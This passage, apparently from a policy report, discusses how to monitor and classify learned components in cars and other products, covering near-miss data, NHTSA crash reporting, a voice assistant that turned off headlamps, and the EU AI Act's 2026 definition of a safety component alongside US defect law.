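The second measurement would detect near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that developers must respond to near misses because waiting for a clear trend in fatal crashes would be irresponsible. Near misses also provide information much sooner. In its BlueCruise investigation, NHTSA found about 63 reports of non-crash incidents for every crash. If the voice assistant had a similar ratio and caused one crash in 100 million hours, a fleet of 100,000 cars would have a crash about every 1,000 days but a reported near miss about every 16 days.

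That ratio is only a rough guide, because owners don't report every near miss and investigators don't learn of every crash. An update could also change the ratio. For example, it could make failures rarer but harder to recover from, so that near misses fell while the danger stayed the same.

Koopman and Wagner accept that developers will have to release self-driving cars before they can be highly confident that the cars are safe, because only large-scale use can provide enough data. They also warn that a heavy tail could make it too expensive to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios that developers are meant to look for under SOTIF. They propose combining as much testing as is practicable with rigorous engineering, monitoring in use and a strong safety culture. An obvious objection is that the public bears the risk while developers learn. Koopman and Wagner reply in part that the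 expected level of safety must already be acceptable at release, and that developers must not use later updates as an excuse for a poor first version. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company had met these conditions.

Some events should trigger a review even if no threshold has been reached. These include an update that changes behaviour, a new tool or connection, a new group of users, and a credible report that the component did something its analysis had ruled out. Someone also needs the authority to change the rating. General Motors had reports of stalling cars for years before it treated the ignition switch as a safety defect.

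### What US crash reports reveal

Regulators also need field data, but NHTSA's crash-reporting requirement applies only if driving automation had been in use. It would not cover a crash that happened because a voice assistant turned off the headlamps while someone was driving manually.

The public sees only part of what manufacturers report. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was reportedly in use, but redactions in the federal records limited what outsiders could learn about the crashes. Without details such as road conditions and software version, outside researchers cannot tell whether several crashes share a cause.

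A few crashes can be enough to prompt an investigation when their details are available. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Both fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 had also involved stopped vehicles, so developers of similar systems already had reason to check their own data for this failure.

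Crash reports can also miss harm that involves no collision. For example, a self-driving car that blocks an ambulance may contribute to a patient's death. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. NHTSA is planning a rule on how to assess automated driving and, according to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory website, will identify measures to predict and track safety outcomes.

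### Two responses to a failure in use

Lynk & Co redesigned its voice control within a day of the February 2026 crash. That one crash showed that a spoken request could leave a driver without headlamps in the dark, no matter how many hours the cars had run without trouble. If earlier drivers had lost their headlamps and restored them in time, counting how often drivers switched them back on by hand could have revealed the problem before anyone crashed.

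Waymo's self-driving taxis have had a more persistent problem with school buses. Tech Brew (2026) described such situations as too common to count as edge cases. Koopman's essay defines an edge case as a situation missing from the training data, so even an everyday situation can be one. He cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the difficulty comes from training one large model to handle the whole driving task, which can make a faulty behavior hard to remove.

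Lynk & Co could remove a command from its assistant because drivers still had a switch. Waymo cannot do the same with its software's control of the brakes, and the closest equivalent would be to keep its taxis off certain streets while school buses are running.

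## Where does the law draw the line between convenience and safety?

Lynk & Co and Waymo were responding to failures that had already happened. In the European Union, a company may have to decide before selling a product whether a learned component in it is a "safety component". The term comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. This classification helps determine whether the component is "high-risk", and therefore whether the company must manage its risks in a prescribed way, check its training data, keep logs and monitor it in use.

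EU lawmakers rewrote the definition in July 2026 to exclude harmless convenience features. But they kept a test based on what happens when the component fails, so a company cannot avoid the definition just by calling its component a convenience.

### Purpose and failure

The new wording is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. A component is a safety component if it meets either of two tests:

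- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or to property.
- Its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety, or property.

The original definition had the same two branches, but the first mentioned only a "safety function" and did not explain the term.

Lawmakers also added three paragraphs to Article 6, which sets the rules for classifying AI as high-risk, and two of them deal with convenience features. Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used only for convenience, automation, quality control, helping users, or making a product or service work more efficiently, as long as that use is unrelated to safety. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

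The definition covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose a learned feature chooses a washing machine's rinse cycle, and a mistake could flood the kitchen without hurting anyone. The definition seems to include the feature, but Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it as a convenience, and Article 6(1b) may not reverse that exclusion. A lawyer could argue that preventing floods is a safety matter, so the exclusion does not apply.

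Recital 7, part of the regulation's introductory text, puts much more weight on the purpose stated by the provider, the company responsible for the AI system. It explains that the provider determines the system's intended purpose and that convenience alone is not a safety function. It introduces the purpose test with the word "First" but does not cover the failure test. The failure test still applies, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them, but someone who read only the recital could easily conclude that the provider's description settles the matter.

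### The Commission's examples

In May 2026, two months before the amendment became law, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explained how the two tests might work in practice.

| AI system | Likely purpose | What a failure could cause | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion control in a household gas appliance | Saving energy | Carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Yes, if the design allows a failure to cause these |
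| Heating schedule based on household habits | Saving energy | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Door timing and obstacle detection in a lift | Efficient operation | Injury to a passenger | It may be |
| Lane assistance in a car | Better user experience | A collision after unexpected steering | It may be |
| Smart thermostat that learns routines | Comfort and efficiency | Discomfort or higher bills | No, unless a failure could endanger someone |
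| Music recommendations in a toy | Entertainment | An unwanted song | No |

The first two systems have the same purpose and could be in the same home, but one affects how the gas burns and the other affects only when the heating comes on. The Commission writes that the failure test depends partly on how much influence the AI has over the product's hazards. This is close to judging a component by its authority.

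The gas example also depends on the rest of the appliance. If a simple sensor reliably cut off the gas before carbon monoxide could build up, a failure of the combustion control might only leave the house cold. The European Commission does not explain whether a provider may count such a safeguard when classifying the AI, though the phrase "if the product is designed in a way" suggests that it may. An STPA analyst would still keep the dangerous command on the list and ask what happens if the sensor also fails.

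The danger in the lane-assistance example is unexpected steering, but in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes the car did not brake for a stationary vehicle. A provider who looked only for sudden steering errors would have missed that danger, although the lane-assistance system would still have counted as a safety component because of the steering.

In a footnote, the Commission says that thermostats, smart door locks and child locks might still qualify, depending on their design and foreseeable use, especially by children and vulnerable people. The provider sells the same thermostat to healthy adults, who might find a heating failure merely annoying, and to frail people, for whom it could be dangerous in winter.

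### "Theoretical" failures

The Commission adds that the likelihood of failure must be more than "a theoretical possibility" and that the failure must lead to danger in the context of the product. This sensibly excludes far-fetched scenarios, such as a toy's choice of song startling a parent who is carrying boiling water. But it is unclear how a provider should apply the condition to a learned component, which may fail in ways that nobody has seen or imagined.

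On a strict reading, the provider needs evidence that the particular failure could realistically occur. Before anyone had heard of the "good night" problem, the car maker could have called it theoretical. This reading would reward companies for testing less, since a company that never looked for dangerous failures would have no evidence of them. It would also make a clean test look more reassuring than it is. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 spoken requests without wrongly turning off the headlamps. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If 100,000 drivers each made one request a night, that would mean up to 30 failures a night.

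On another reading, the provider assumes that the component will sometimes produce a wrong output and considers whether that output could realistically hurt someone. The assistant can turn off the headlamps, and a driver in the dark can crash, so the danger is more than theoretical even if nobody can name the phrase that would cause it. This reading fits the draft better, because the Commission counts false positives, misclassification and gradual drift as failures and lists an "unforeseen input data format" as a possible cause. It would make little sense to include unforeseen causes and then require the provider to have foreseen them. However, the word "likelihood" somewhat supports the stricter reading, and a provider with a commercial reason to prefer it could make a respectable argument.

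Neither reading helps if nobody has noticed the path to harm. A provider who did not know that bright cabin lamps could fool the light sensor would probably, in good faith, classify an assistant that controls only those lamps as harmless. Once somebody discovers the path, the provider can no longer defend that classification.

The phrase "failure or malfunctioning" leaves another gap, since it may not cover harm from a component that works correctly. An assistant that turns off the headlamps after mishearing a request has clearly failed, but one that correctly obeys "turn off all the lights" arguably has not. All the Commission's examples of failures are departures from correct behaviour, much like malfunctions in ISO 26262. The gap does not change the result for the assistant, because it can also mishear. It could matter for a learned feature that correctly starts a car's engine on request,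 even in a closed garage.

### Are the guidelines final?

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned, and the Commission aimed to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. There is no sign that it had done so by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on other new Commission guidance but does not mention final guidelines on classification.

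The draft also quotes the definition from before the July amendment, so the Commission will have to revise it. Much of the draft's reasoning should still apply, because recital 7 repeats several of its points about safety functions almost word for word. The final version will not be binding either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

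### Is the voice assistant a safety component?

The answer depends on what the assistant can do. The table applies the two tests to five versions of it.

| Version | Intended to reduce risk? | Could a failure endanger someone? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only the media player | No | Only through distraction | Probably not |
| Can turn off the headlamps | No | Yes, by leaving the driver in the dark | Yes |
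| Same, but an interlock blocks the command on dark roads | No | Not in this way while the interlock works | Arguable |
| Answers questions about the car in free text | No | Yes, if the driver follows bad advice about the brakes | Arguable |
| Warns drivers who sound drowsy | Yes | Yes, if it stays silent and the driver relies on it | Yes |

The second version is the example car as first described. Article 6(1a) does not help its maker, because lighting the road is a safety-related aspect of driving. Even if it were not, Article 6(1b) would apply.

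Whether the free-text version is safety-relevant is arguable, because any harm depends on a person acting on what it says. The Commission's definition of endangerment includes enabling a hazardous operation, which could cover telling a driver to keep going with failing brakes. However, nearly all the draft's examples involve AI that controls equipment directly, so it gives providers little help deciding how much a driver's own judgement should count.

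### From safety component to high-risk

A safety component is high-risk only if EU law also requires a third-party conformity assessment for the product that contains it. In this assessment, an independent body checks the product against the legal requirements. Under Article 6(1c), an assessment required only for reasons other than safety, such as radio interference, does not count. A connected thermostat would not become high-risk just because an independent body had to check its radio.

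For some products, manufacturers can avoid the outside check by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has formally recognised. The European Commission still treats these products as meeting the condition, because the law subjects them to extra scrutiny. A product that no outsider has examined could therefore contain a high-risk component. The amended AI Act keeps this option, but only for manufacturers that also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. That is difficult at present. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development.

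Law firms have drawn different conclusions about how far the draft reaches. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* credits the Commission with resisting pressure to interpret the high-risk category expansively. Osborne Clarke calls the interpretation of the assessment condition expansive and expects it to catch substantially more AI systems. These views are compatible because the Commission excludes most comfort features at the first step, but makes the assessment condition fairly easy to meet once a component counts as a safety component.

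A provider also cannot rely on dividing an AI system into small parts. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems* says the Commission may treat connected AI systems as a single system. If one learned model transcribes the driver's speech and another selects the command, the car maker would probably have to assess them together. This addresses part of the boundary problem that can arise in a HARA. It may not help when the other component is a conventional lamp controller, which might not count as AI.

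Manufacturers need approval from a national authority, called type approval, before they can sell cars in the EU. Type approval looks like a third-party assessment, so the headlamp version of the assistant is probably high-risk. But the Commission explains the third-party condition using procedures for products such as toys and machines, and does not discuss type approval.

### Which duties follow

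Even if the assistant is high-risk, most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to it directly. The act divides regulated products into two lists. Section A includes toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices, and high-risk AI in these products must meet all the requirements. Section B includes cars, aircraft and trains, and only a few articles apply to high-risk AI in them, mainly the classification rule, rules on real-world testing and provisions that amend other laws.

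Lawmakers expect the separate laws on Section B products to incorporate matching requirements "in due course", but the amending regulation sets no deadline for cars. Until the EU changes its vehicle rules, labelling the assistant high-risk under the AI Act may therefore have less practical effect than assigning its ASIL.

| Example | Safety component? | High-risk? | Source of the main AI duties |
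|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant that can turn off a car's headlamps | Yes | Probably | Vehicle law, once the EU adds them |
| Gas combustion control whose failure could produce carbon monoxide | Yes | Yes | The AI Act, from August 2028 |
| Vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Yes | Depends on the Machinery Regulation | Machinery law, by August 2028 |
| Thermostat whose failure causes only discomfort | No | No | No high-risk duties |

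The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products take effect on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late standards and on member states that had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

A company that has sold at least one unit of a product type and model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For a product with a learned component, the exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. The amending regulation contains no guidance on how to treat retraining, which leaves the hardware and the code around the learned component unchanged.

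### Machines that keep learning

The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B because two sets of rules might otherwise have overlapped. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. These must reflect the AI Act's own requirements, including quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers set no such deadline for cars.

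The Machinery Regulation, most of which applies from January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and of similar systems built into machines. Manufacturers cannot avoid this assessment by following harmonised standards. "Self-evolving" clearly covers a component that continues to learn in use. It is less clear whether it also covers a model that stopped learning after development, as many commercial models do.

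The regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. Under the regulation, the part must perform a safety function and its failure must endanger people, whereas either is enough under the AI Act. The European Commission therefore tells providers to use only the AI Act's definition when classifying AI.

The difference matters for a machine like the South Korean robot that lifted boxes of peppers. Suppose a European manufacturer builds one with an arm strong enough to kill, guided by a learned vision system whose only purpose is to find boxes. If the system could mistake a person for a box, it would be a safety component under the AI Act's failure test. But it performs no safety function, so the rule on self-evolving components would not require an outside assessment. An ordinary box-lifting robot is also not on the regulation's list of machines that need one, so the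 vision system would probably not be high-risk.

Other parts of the Machinery Regulation would still protect people near the robot. Manufacturers must assess the risks of every machine. If a control system has self-evolving behaviour and operates with some autonomy, they must also ensure that it cannot make the machine act outside a defined task and movement space. That rule limits what the machine can do, so it could protect people from failures that nobody had listed. It would not protect someone who had to enter the movement space to check a sensor, as the worker in South Korea did.

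### How US law treats defects

US vehicle law has no similar category of safety component. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no authority approves a model before sale. If a vehicle turns out to have a safety-related defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and provide a remedy. The law defines motor vehicle safety as protecting the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury, and a convenience feature can create such a risk just as a brake can.

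General Motors and the government argued in court over these words in the 1970s. In a 1975 case, wheels had broken on some of GM's pickup trucks, and the company blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, including failures caused by abuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The court excluded failures from ordinary wear and said that what counts as "significant" depends on the circumstances, including how important the part is to safe driving.

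In a 1977 case about a steering part that could break on certain Cadillacs, GM argued that the failures happened mainly at low speed, as when parking. The court still found an unreasonable risk, because a driver who suddenly cannot steer is in obvious danger. Another 1977 case concerned carburettors that could leak fuel and start engine fires. The court held that the government did not have to wait for serious injuries if the defect was as dangerous as a sudden fire and more fires were certain to happen.

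Under these rulings, a regulator could demand a recall of the voice assistant without first deciding whether it was a safety component or why it had misunderstood a request. Blaming drivers for using ambiguous phrases would not be much of a defence, since a manufacturer can foresee such phrases. The regulator would still have to show a significant number of failures, and the result could depend on how it counted them. If 50 drivers lost their headlamps after 50 different phrases, a manufacturer might describe 50 unrelated mistakes, while the regulator could describe a single defect that allowed a voice command to leave a driver without light.

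The weakness of this approach is that the public uses the vehicle while evidence accumulates. Manufacturers are also usually the first to judge whether they have a safety defect, and GM took years to recall cars with its faulty ignition switch. The American and European approaches overlap, because EU authorities can also order recalls and US manufacturers must meet some standards before sale. But the American test handles unpredicted failures better because it is applied after they happen.

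### The dispute over a narrower definition

The European Parliament and Council argued that the old definition was too vague for companies to tell whether it applied to them, and that it could classify AI as high-risk without good reason. Documenting and testing a harmless thermostat as if it were dangerous would use up money and skilled staff. The operator of the South Texas nuclear plant had sought relief from a similar burden. Companies also know what they intend a product to do long before they know how it will fail, so a test based on purpose is easier to apply early in a project.

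Critics reply, with good reason, that the company writes the statement of purpose and saves money if the component falls outside the definition. The European Commission itself rates the provider's control as "high" under the purpose test and "lower" under the failure test. Even an honestly stated purpose can be a poor guide to danger, as it was for keyless ignition.

Public reactions mostly concerned the amendments as a whole. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the consumer organisation BEUC criticised the deal for weakening key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification. These comments show little about how either side views the definition of a safety component.

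The amendment changed the law less than either argument suggests. A convenience feature whose failure could injure someone was a safety component before July 2026 and still is. The bigger risk is that companies will misapply the new text. An engineer who reads that convenience features do not qualify as safety components may skip the failure analysis that Article 6(1b) depends on.

The AI Act does little to catch that mistake. It separately lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, in which AI is normally high-risk, and a provider who claims an exemption for one of them must document the reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The act has no matching duty for a provider who decides that part of a product is not a safety component. Product law usually requires a risk assessment of the whole product, but if that assessment covers the voice assistant only as a media control, it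 may contain nothing about the headlamps for an inspector to question.
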